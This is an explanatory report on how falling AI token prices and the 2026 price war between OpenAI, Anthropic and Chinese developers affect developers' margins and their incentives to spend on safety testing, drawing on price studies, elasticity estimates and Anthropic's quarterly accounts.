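# How falling AI prices affect developers' incentives to invest in safety

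## Prices, margins and safety spending: the terms of the question

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains large AI models and sells access to them. The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen several-fold a year, and during 2026 the leading developers began to cut prices against one another. Developers also spend money and time on safety by testing models for dangerous abilities, filtering harmful requests and sometimes holding back a release. Falling prices could raise or lower that spending. A company with thin margins and a model that rivals will soon overtake may do less safety work, while one that suddenly has ten times the users has more to lose from an accident and more revenue to spend on preventing one. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what has become cheaper and for whom.

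### How an AI developer earns and spends

Developers measure the use of their models in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. Business customers mostly pay per million tokens, at separate rates for the text a model reads (input), the text it writes (output) and text it processed earlier in the same conversation (cached input). *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million tokens for input, $20 for output and $0.20 for cached input. At those rates, a request with 5,000 tokens of new input, 2,000 tokens of output and 200,000 cached tokens costs ten cents: two for the input, four for the output and four for the cache.

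PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) explains why output costs more than input. A model processes a prompt in one parallel pass, but it generates output one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the entire model from memory again. Developers reduce this cost by batching requests, so that one fetch serves many customers. The cost of a token therefore depends partly on how busy the machines are.

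Consumers more often pay a flat monthly subscription. Google cut the price of its entry-level plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). A subscriber pays the same for ten requests as for a thousand, so the developer bears the cost of heavy use. It also bears the whole cost of free users. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimate in *Can AI companies become profitable?* that free users took 40% to 50% of the computing power OpenAI used to serve its models in 2025. Companies differ in their mix of subscription and pay-by-use revenue. About 80% of Anthropic's $16.28 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses paying by use, according to the company's share prospectus, as reported in Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). Changes in token prices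 therefore affect its revenue quickly.

The main distinction in a developer's spending is between one-time costs and costs that recur with each request. Training a model, along with the research and failed experiments behind it, costs the same whether the model answers a million questions or a trillion. Serving each request uses additional chip time and electricity. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving tokens to customers at $2.4 billion in that half-year, and its computing and infrastructure costs for research and development at $9.7 billion, about four times as much.

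Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of serving customers, as a share of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues calculated it for the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. Revenue was about $6 billion and serving cost about $4 billion, which leaves a gross margin of roughly 30%. When they also subtracted salaries, marketing and administration, but not research and development, OpenAI about broke even. According to Anthropic's accounts, the company took in $2.08 for every dollar of computing cost in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) points out that this cost includes training new models, so gross margin can't be calculated from that figure.

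A model also has a limited selling period, the time between its release and the arrival of something better from a rival or from the same company. It pays back its development only if

monthly revenue × gross margin × months on sale > development cost.

For GPT-5, the left side comes to about $1.5 billion × 0.3 × 4, or $1.8 billion. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. Sevilla and colleagues do not conclude that GPT-5 was a bad investment, since a strong model attracts customers and investors, and much of the research carries over to the next one. The formula is still useful because price competition can shrink both the margin and the number of months at once.

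### Cost, price and the experience curve

Cost is what the developer pays to produce something, and price is what the customer pays for it. A price can fall because the cost fell, or because the developer accepted a smaller margin. Anthropic attributed Opus 5.5's lower price to a lower cost, saying the model takes less computing power to serve than its predecessor. PitchBook notes that a price cut without such a saving reduces gross margin.

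The effect of a price cut on a developer's budget depends on whether costs fall as fast as prices. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens and pays $4 to serve them, for a gross margin of 60%. If price and cost both fall tenfold, to $1 and $0.40, the margin is still 60%, but gross profit per million tokens drops from $6 to $0.60. The developer must sell ten times as many tokens to earn the same gross profit. If the price falls tenfold but the cost only fivefold, to $0.80, the margin drops to 20%, and the developer must sell thirty times as many. Total gross profit can therefore shrink while margins hold steady, or grow while they fall, depending on how much more customers buy.

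"The price of AI" can mean two things. The fixed-capability price is the lowest price at which a customer can buy a set level of performance on a given date. To measure it, the research organisation Epoch AI takes the score of a well-known model, such as GPT-4, on a benchmark (a standard test) and tracks the price of the cheapest model that scores at least as well over time. The frontier price is the price of using the most capable model on sale at a given date. The two can move in opposite directions. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed-capability prices fell five- to tenfold a year while the cost of running frontier models rose.

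A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task. Many recent models write out long intermediate "reasoning" before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. To compare the cost of finishing the same test, Gundlach and colleagues multiply the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens.

For costs in other industries, the standard description is the experience curve: the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output, meaning everything produced so far, doubles. T. P. Wright first noted the pattern in aircraft production in 1936. In symbols,

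C = aQ^(-b)

where C is the cost of a unit, Q is cumulative output, a is the cost of the first unit and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling Q multiplies C by 2^(-b), so each doubling removes a fraction 1 - 2^(-b) of the cost. That fraction is the learning rate.

At a learning rate of 20%, each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost to 80% of its previous level, so n doublings leave 0.8^n of the original cost. A tenfold fall requires 0.8^n = 0.1, which gives n = ln(0.1)/ln(0.8), or about 10.3 doublings. Cumulative output must therefore grow by a factor of roughly 1,280, which would take a little over a decade if it doubled every year.

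The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2017) cites a review in which most measured rates lie between 5% and 40%. A tenfold fall takes about 4.5 doublings, or 23 times the output, at a rate of 40%, but about 45 doublings at 5%, so in practice it never happens at the lower rate.

The experience curve does not establish that production causes the savings. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested it on 51 products and technologies and found that it often forecasts no better than assuming costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. This is because cumulative output in most industries grows at a steady rate, so the data cannot separate the effect of output from the effect of time. Falling costs can also cause output to rise, since people buy more of a product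 when it gets cheaper. The curve also describes costs rather than prices, so it does not show how much of a saving reaches customers. Prices might even fall before costs do, because, as Way and colleagues mention, a firm that expects its costs to fall as it produces more has a motive to sell very cheaply now and gain an advantage in size.

### What counts as safety spending

Safety spending is the money, computing power, staff time and accepted delay that a developer devotes to making a model less likely to cause harm. A fall in prices may affect these four differently.

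Per-model safety cost arises once for each model, however many customers use it. An example is a round of tests before release in which biologists try to get the model to help them make a pathogen. Per-token safety cost grows with use. If a second, smaller model screens every request for signs of a cyberattack, a busy day means more screening. Accepted delay is the time a developer holds back a finished model for safety reasons, such as a month for further testing. The developer may pay the testers very little, but it gives up a month of sales from a model with a short selling period. The profit it gives up is the delay cost. Longer-term research is not tied to a particular product. Interpretability research, for example, tries to work out from a model's internal calculations why it behaves as it does. Its results may take years to become useful, and rivals can use them too once the developer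 publishes them.

Safety spending overlaps with product spending. Making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both the product and its safety, so an accountant could book the work under either category.

Crowding out means a fall in safety spending caused by pressure on price or time. The fall can be absolute, with fewer dollars or fewer weeks of testing, or relative to risk. A developer that doubles its safety budget while its models take on ten times as much consequential work has spent more, but its spending may have fallen relative to risk. Measuring safety spending as a share of revenue can also mislead, because neither the difficulty of making a model safe nor the damage it could do necessarily changes in proportion to sales.

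### Why a profitable firm may still underspend

Low margins are one possible cause of low safety spending. Another is that developers bear only part of the harm their models cause. If somebody uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer bears some of the harm through lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation. Outsiders bear the rest, including patients who never bought anything from the developer. Economists call this harm to outsiders an externality.

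Suppose that $100 million of extra testing would lower the chance of a $50 billion accident by one percentage point. The expected saving is $500 million, so for society as a whole the testing is a bargain. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected saving is $50 million, and on commercial grounds it should decline. More generally, a developer that looks only to its own profit buys additional safety as long as

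reduction in risk × total harm × developer's share of the harm > cost of the measure,

while the public interest would leave out the third term.

Gross margin does not appear in that inequality, so a developer earning 80% and one earning 10% could face the same calculation and both reject the testing. Margins can still matter indirectly, through the developer's share. A company cannot lose more than it has, and one that expects large future profits has more to lose from a scandal. Its reputation rent is the part of those profits that exceeds normal returns and would vanish if customers found the company had cut quality. Even a very large reputation rent may fall short of the harm to outsiders, so high prices do not guarantee as much safety spending as the public would want.

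Some companies have tried to write a wider duty into their legal form. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects and a stated public purpose. This allows the company to spend money without a commercial return, but the people who run it decide how much. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as playing down how willing Anthropic is to make real sacrifices for safety.

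### Two causal chains

According to the crowding-out claim, when costs fall for all developers, competition drives prices down and margins narrow. Cheaper and better models also arrive sooner, so each model has fewer months to earn back its development costs. Developers then cut safety spending, the claim goes, because customers rarely see safety work and much of its benefit goes to other people. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, raised the popular form of this worry, asking whether there was a race to the bottom after OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other.

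Each step in this chain depends on a further condition. Prices follow costs down only if customers can switch easily. Margins narrow only if prices fall faster than costs. Thinner margins reduce safety spending only if that spending depends on current profit, which is doubtful for a company that is funded by investors or does only the testing required by law.

The opposite claim starts from the same fall in costs. Cheaper AI finds more uses, so volume grows and a per-model safety cost spreads over more tokens: $20 million of testing adds 20 cents per million tokens to a model that processes 100 trillion of them, and 2 cents if it processes ten times as many. Screening also gets cheaper to the extent that AI models do it. Meanwhile, more customers depend on the product and more revenue depends on its reputation, so an accident would cost the developer more. On this argument, the developer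 therefore buys more safety.

This chain also has weak points. Cheaper tokens do not reduce the cost of human experts or of a month's delay. Use also has to grow enough to offset the lower price. In the testing example, if the price per million tokens drops from $10 to $1 while use grows tenfold, revenue stays at $1 billion and the $20 million spent on tests remains 2% of it. If use only triples, revenue falls to $300 million and the same tests take almost 7%. Economists call the percentage rise in use for each one percent fall in price the price elasticity of demand. A price cut raises revenue only if elasticity is above one, and if it is below one, the developer has less money than before to make a more widely used model safe.

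## How fast AI prices have fallen, and why

The faster prices fall, the more customers must buy for revenue to hold up. Published estimates of the decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. In November 2024, Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. Few reasoning models were on sale then, and researchers have since measured the decline using more prices and several methods.

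### Measuring the decline

Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching given scores on six benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and users' preferences between chatbots. On one of them, a set of PhD-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, GPT-4 scored 33%. In March 2023, reaching that score required GPT-4, which cost $37.50 per million tokens (a blend of the input and output rates). A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched that score for 50 cents, and by December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 beat it for 12 cents. The exponential trend Epoch AI fitted to these prices falls by a factor of 40 a year.

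Across all the benchmarks and score levels, prices fell at rates between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. The 900-fold rate is based on very little data. Going by the study's data table, it is for matching GPT-4o's score on the same science test, and the trend is based on four models released between May and December 2024. The price fell about 60-fold in those seven months, from $7.50 to 12 cents, and the 900-fold rate assumes the same pace for a full year. The 9-fold rate is for writing short programs at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Epoch AI tracked for eighteen months. Epoch AI cautioned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not last.

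Gundlach and colleagues, whose estimate is five- to tenfold a year, worked with more prices over a later period. They collected the lowest available token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, using archived pages of the comparison site Artificial Analysis. For GPQA Diamond they had 138 prices for 93 models. From the cost of running each benchmark at those prices, they estimated

log(benchmark cost) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time

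The score enters as ln(Y/(1 − Y)), where Y is the share of correct answers, because a gain from 90% to 95% usually takes more computing power than one from 50% to 55%. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the cost falls among models with equal scores. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both price and score, since a buyer would have little reason to choose it.

The cost fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems (5.3 to 25.9). The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, is 4.7-fold, but it comes from only 13 prices, and the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost might not have fallen at all.

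Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their figures are lower than Epoch AI's. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, which a price per token leaves out. Epoch AI's data also include the market's first years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and contain far fewer models for each trend. The rate also depends heavily on performance level. The cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 31-fold a year among the highest-scoring models, but only 1.7-fold among the lowest-scoring.

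Epoch AI has since moved closer to the lower range. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) puts the decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. It treats Epoch AI's earlier study as poor evidence, because that study ignored reasoning models and because developers may have tuned small models to well-known benchmarks. In its example from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer 27% of the problems correctly in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The cost fell only about threefold because the price per token nearly tripled, so the token price alone would have wrongly suggested that the cost had risen.

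Tuning to benchmarks is also a problem for the five- to tenfold estimate. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar work, so the price of getting real work done has probably fallen more slowly than the price of reaching a given benchmark score. It's hard to say by how much.

The lowest estimates come from Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, who compiled 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and sorted models into economy, mid-tier and flagship groups. For each group Du fitted

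P(t) = P₀e^(−λt)

where P₀ is the starting price, t is time in years and λ is the rate of decline. The half-life, the time in which the price halves, is ln(2)/λ. It comes to 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, equal to annual falls of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. The fits are loose, explaining 19% and 31% of the variation in log prices. For flagships the curve explains 3%, so there is hardly an exponential trend to speak of.

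These rates are so low because Du does not hold performance constant. The boundaries between the groups depend largely on price. A model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens is a flagship, and one below 50 cents is an economy model. When a company sells GPT-4's abilities for 10 cents, Du counts another economy model and records no fall in the price of flagships. These half-lives therefore miss most of the decline that Epoch AI measured, which happens between the groups. Du's numbers may be more useful for understanding a developer's revenue, though. Developers keep replacing their models, so their income depends on the price they can charge for their current flagship or cheap model, whatever it can do.

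### The best models cost more to run

The cost of using the best available model, by contrast, has risen. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on each of their three benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. These estimates rest on only five to seven models per benchmark, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the upward trend is clear. A small gain at the top can require much more computing. If each unit of computing gets ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

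Some of the progress in AI comes from customers' willingness to spend more. When Gundlach and colleagues compared models that cost the same to run, scores on GPQA Diamond improved about half as fast. Holding cost constant made less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

List prices for the top models rose in 2026 too. In April OpenAI doubled the price of its leading model when it released GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol launched at the same price in June, but GPT-6 Astra, which became OpenAI's top model in September, costs $10 and $50. So a customer who always buys OpenAI's best model paid four times as much per input token in September as in early April, although by then far cheaper models could do what the April model did.

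Bills can grow both because customers move up to better models and because they use more of the cheap ones. Woolf reproduces figures from Vercel, a company that routes its customers' requests to many developers' models. By October 2026 the average cost per token on its service had dropped to 43% of the April level, but total spending had risen, so token use must have grown more than 2.3-fold in half a year. Demand looks elastic, with an elasticity above one, but Vercel may also have gained customers, and the models improved over the same months, so price alone does not explain the growth.

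### The price war of 2026

Chinese developers began cutting prices first. After prices rose early in the year, DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May, and ByteDance and Tencent followed in June, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper Global Times. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Its small V4 Flash model went on sale in April at 14 cents for input and 28 cents for output.

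The table lists the American price changes that followed, in dollars per million tokens. The dates and most prices are from Woolf, and the prices for GPT-5.6 Terra are from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The last column shows what the request described earlier (5,000 tokens of new input, 2,000 of output and 200,000 cached) would cost at each set of prices.

| Date (2026) | Move | Input | Output | Cached input | Cost of the request |
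|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.00 | 30.00 | 0.50 | 18.5¢ |
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.50 | 15.00 | 0.25 | 9.3¢ |
| 26 June | OpenAI announces GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 6.00 | 0.10 | 3.7¢ |
| 30 June | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5 at a launch discount | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 7.0¢ |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 0.50 | 17.5¢ |
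| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.00 | 12.00 | 0.20 | 7.4¢ |
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.74¢ |
| 10 August | Anthropic makes the Sonnet 5 discount permanent | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 7.0¢ |
| 21 August | OpenAI discounts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 | 14.0¢ |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 | 20.0¢ |
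| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 10.00 | 50.00 | 1.00 | 35.0¢ |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 | 7.0¢ |
| 22 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.35¢ |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 | 10.0¢ |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 5.0¢ |

In three months, the price of the request fell by a factor of more than ten on the Luna line and 3.7 on the Sol line. Both comparisons assume that each new model uses the same number of tokens as the one before, which is rarely exactly true.

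Some of the largest price cuts don't appear in the input and output prices. Fable 5.1 has the same headline prices as Fable 5, but Anthropic lowered the rate for cached input from $1 to 25 cents, which cuts the cost of the request from 35 cents to 20. Woolf puts the saving at 70% to 75% for coding agents, which are programs that work through long tasks and reread the conversation at every step. That figure holds only if cached tokens make up nearly the whole bill. In the table, Opus 5.5 costs 43% less than Opus 5, close to the 40% saving that Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) gives for typical workloads.

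The companies' own comparisons suggest that the price of a fixed level of performance fell faster in 2026 than in the academic estimates. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) puts the cost of a task on the newly discounted Luna at about 6% of what a comparable leading model cost a year earlier, a 17-fold fall. According to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026), OpenAI said after the September releases that GPT-6 Luna matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's internal test of factual accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Sellers pick comparisons that favor their products, so these numbers are probably near the top of the range.

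By late September some American models were cheaper than the Chinese ones that had put pressure on them. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 15 cents for input and 60 cents for output in quiet hours, and double that at peak times. Even the quiet-hours prices were higher than GPT-6 Luna's, and the quiet-hours output price was more than twice what DeepSeek charged for V4 Flash in April. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, at 14 and 28 cents, still undercut Luna on output. Larger Chinese models cost considerably more. Moonshot's Kimi K3 sold for $3 and $15 in August, more than GPT-5.6 Terra after its price cut, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 noted in *中美AI大模型竞争加剧* (2026), an article on growing competition between Chinese and American models.

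Some of the discounts are temporary. OpenAI guaranteed the August discount on GPT-5.6 Sol only until 21 November, though it told Franzen that the GPT-6 Sol and Luna prices were permanent. Google charges 75 cents and $3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its price list shows both rates doubling on 1 January 2027.

### Lower costs or thinner margins

From the outside, a price cut that passes on a saving looks the same as one that eats into the margin. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing open-weight models with the rest. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so they assume that competition already keeps its price near the cost of serving it. The price of open-weight models should then follow costs, and a faster fall among other models would reflect shrinking margins. For hardware they use an earlier estimate that the cost of a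 given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1.4. Their figures then break down roughly like this, with competition as the rate for all models divided by the rate for open-weight ones:

science questions: 5.3 ≈ 3.2 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 1.2 (competition)

competition mathematics: 11.7 ≈ 3.3 (algorithms) × 1.4 (hardware) × 2.5 (competition)

"Algorithms" covers every improvement apart from cheaper hardware. One is the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Du cites DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion at a time, an 18-fold reduction. Another is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Developers have also taught models to reach an answer with less written reasoning.

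The competition factor is the least certain of the three. On both benchmarks, the confidence interval for open-weight models overlaps heavily with the one for all models, so the true factor could be one, meaning competition had no effect. The method would also miss a price war that lowered the prices of open-weight models just as much, for instance if the companies hosting them sold at a loss to win customers.

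Du gives competition a larger role, at least from May 2024. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, compared with $30 for GPT-4, and DeepSeek entered the market at 14 cents. Du used a Chow test, which checks whether a trend changes at a particular date, and found the strongest evidence of a change in that month, with a p-value of 0.005. But Du tested many dates and picked the one with the strongest result, which makes a low p-value much more likely to occur by chance. The timing also doesn't establish that competition caused the change, because GPT-4o may simply have been cheaper to run.

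Du's breakdown of costs has a similar weakness. It attributes about 104% of the decline to a residual and slightly less than zero to better chips, and Du concludes that software drove prices down. But a residual contains everything the other terms leave out, which would include lower margins. The near-zero figure for chips is also hard to reconcile with the 30% a year that Gundlach and colleagues use. Du has a better argument for wide margins in the price of early reasoning models. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, and within months DeepSeek offered its own reasoning model, R1, for 55 cents. Du infers that most of OpenAI's price reflected market power, but some of the gap could have come from a cheaper design or from DeepSeek accepting losses.

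OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80% in July. The company attributed its price cuts to greater efficiency and gave figures for two improvements. Rewritten low-level code lowered the cost of serving the model by 20%, and a series of experiments raised the efficiency of token generation by more than 15%. If both gains apply in full, together they reduce cost by about 30%. Suppose Luna sold for $1 and cost 29 cents to serve before the cut. A 30% saving would lower the cost to about 20 cents, which is the new price. So if these were the only savings, Luna needed a gross margin of about 71% or more before the cut to break even after it.

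OpenAI also mentions better routing of requests and smarter handling of context but gives no numbers for them, so the full saving may have been larger. To explain Luna's price cut, it would have had to be much larger and arrive quickly, because OpenAI made the cut three weeks after launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The article also describes growing pressure from cheap Chinese open-weight models. Woolf points to OpenAI's chart of quality against cost per task, on which Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro at the old price. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI launched Luna with a wide profit margin and gave up a good part of it when customers had a cheaper alternative. Terra's 20% cut, by contrast, roughly matches the savings OpenAI stated.

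The September cuts are harder to judge because they came with new models, which may well cost less to serve. OpenAI and Anthropic both described the cuts as efficiency savings passed on to customers, while Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-payments company Ramp, told Nolan that the two were in a price war that was reducing their ability to profit. Both accounts can be true, since competition can push a company to pass on savings it could otherwise keep. Woolf says programmers can now change models with a single setting in their coding tool. Du's figures also fit this explanation, as they show OpenAI's market share falling from 65% to 34% in the three years to early 2026.

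### Whether AI follows an experience curve

Epoch AI, Gundlach and colleagues, and Du all fitted prices against time. None of them tested whether prices fall with cumulative output, as an experience curve predicts, so a steady fall over time is not yet evidence for one.

The learning rate an experience curve would need to match the fall in prices depends almost entirely on how fast output grows, and the price studies contain no data on that. If the industry's cumulative token output grows tenfold a year, or about 3.3 doublings, a fivefold annual fall in price implies a learning rate of 38%, and a tenfold fall implies 50%. These rates are at or above the top of the range in most other industries. If cumulative output only triples each year, the implied rates are 64% and 77%, which would be extraordinary. With tenfold output growth and only the threefold annual gain from algorithms counted,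 the rate is an unremarkable 28%.

A proper test would need data on the cost of serving tokens, since prices also move with margins. It would also need a consistent unit of output, because a token from GPT-6 Astra is a different product from a token from GPT-3, and experience with one model may not carry over to the next. Finally, it would need a rule for whose output to count. If engineers learn mainly from running their own systems, a company's own volume should matter, but published methods and open-weight models let companies benefit from each other's work.

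The test also works only if output grows unevenly. Lafond and colleagues found in other industries that steady growth makes the effect of output indistinguishable from the effect of time. Open-weight models may offer a way around this, because many companies host the same model at once and some serve far more tokens than others. If hosts with more accumulated output had lower costs, even after adjusting for how busy their machines were, that would be evidence of learning from production. Without that adjustment, the comparison would mostly measure the savings from batching current requests.

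The known causes suggest that production explains only part of the decline. Chip makers improve their hardware for many buyers, and researchers can develop a mixture-of-experts design or distil a model before selling any tokens. But revenue pays for much of that research, and heavy traffic gives engineers more to learn from and more reason to cut costs by even a few percent.

The reason a developer's costs fall affects how far it might cut prices. If they fall mainly because it has served more tokens than its rivals, selling at a loss for a while can pay off later. If they fall mainly through research that rivals can copy within months, the extra sales it gains by selling at a loss give it little lasting cost advantage, and it would need another reason to keep prices that low, such as winning customers who will stay.

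## Whether falling prices squeeze developers' margins

A developer's gross profit on a model is

gross profit = (price − unit cost) × volume

so lower costs or higher volume can make up for a price cut like the 80% that OpenAI took off Luna. Take again a developer that charges $10 per million tokens and pays $4 to serve them. If its price and cost both fall by 80%, a fivefold rise in volume restores its gross profit. A second developer makes the same price cut, to $2, but lowers its cost only to $1.60. Its gross profit per million tokens drops from $6 to 40 cents, so its volume must rise 15-fold, even though it cut its costs by 60%.

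Whether customers will buy that much more depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the elasticity ε is constant over the whole price change,

new volume ÷ old volume = (old price ÷ new price)^ε

so cutting a price to a fifth multiplies volume by 5^ε. The first developer breaks even at an elasticity of one. The second needs 5^ε = 15, which gives ε = ln(15)/ln(5), or about 1.68.

### How strongly customers respond to price

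Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the price elasticity of demand from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes customers' requests to many companies' models. Several companies often host the same model there at different prices. The preferred estimates hold model quality fixed by comparing how many tokens each host sold as its price changed from day to day relative to other hosts of the same model. The estimated elasticity was just above one.

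If the elasticity estimate of 1.1 is right, an 80% price cut multiplies volume by 5.9. Gross profit then rises by 17% for the first developer, whose costs fall as fast as its prices, and drops by 61% for the second, whose costs fall more slowly.

The short-run elasticity for the whole market is probably lower than this estimate. When a host cuts its price, some of its new customers come from other hosts of the same model, which adds to its volume but not to total use. This is one reason Demirer and colleagues doubt that cheaper tokens raise total spending in the short run. They could also only partly correct for the effect of demand on prices. A host running out of capacity may raise its price just as customers arrive, which makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are.

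*Tokens Aren't Fungible*, another analysis of OpenRouter data, estimates the elasticity at almost exactly one and finds that price explains only 18% of the variation in token volume within a given model. The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance because both describe the same marketplace, whose customers can switch models unusually easily.

Neither estimate covers the long run. In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same market, Fradkin (2025) pointed out that customers may respond differently to a brief discount and to a lasting fall in prices. A company that sees a week of low prices on OpenRouter might move some existing work there. If it expects prices to stay low for years, it can build products that were previously too expensive to run. The long-run elasticity is probably higher, but it would have to be well above anything measured so far to rescue the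 second developer.

Customers also respond to falling prices by buying better models. According to Demirer and colleagues, the price of performance that was state of the art in 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold by late 2025, yet the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. A developer that keeps releasing better models can therefore keep its revenue per token steady even as its old models lose nearly all their value. Open-weight models handled under 30% of the tokens even though they cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability. Most firms that used several models still sent over 90% of their usage to one of them. These patterns give a leading developer some room to keep its margins, at least while it leads, but on OpenRouter a top model typically held first place for only a few months.

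### Anthropic's accounts during the price war

Anthropic is the best available test case because it earns most of its revenue from pay-by-use customers and published quarterly accounts before selling shares to the public. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue, according to Parekh (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents per dollar and made an operating profit of $974 million. Revenue that quarter was 1,368% higher than a year earlier, while compute costs were 300% higher. The price of a given level of performance fell several-fold over the same period, so growth in use and demand for better models far outweighed the decline.

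The trend reversed in the third quarter, with the price war under way. The table shows Anthropic's 2026 results in billions of dollars, based on Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and Sacra's investor-research profile, *Anthropic*. The compute costs for the first two quarters are calculated from Sacra's totals and ratios.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue | Revenue left after compute | Operating result |
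|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | 3.4 | $0.72 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.6 | $0.48 | 6.0 | +1.0 |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | $0.58 | 7.1 | −0.6 |

Anthropic gave two reasons for the loss other than price competition. It had bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, and it recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The purchase of expensive compute also suggests that Anthropic was short of computing capacity rather than customers. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that the company plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

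Anthropic estimated that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If the company had collected that money on the same usage, compute would have taken 56% of revenue instead of 58%. Lower prices therefore account for about two points of the ten-point rise in compute's share of revenue.

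Falling prices mattered more for profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and the charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. With the extra $600 million, it would have been about 18%. Compute costs still reduced the margin more than falling prices did, but other costs, such as staff, grew more slowly than revenue and offset part of the decline.

Both calculations assume that customers would have used as much at the old prices, so they overstate what the cuts cost. But the third quarter includes little of the price war's later stages. Claude Opus 5.5 went on sale at its lower price only nine days before the quarter ended. The fourth quarter will be a better test, particularly if Anthropic has replaced some of its short-term compute by then.

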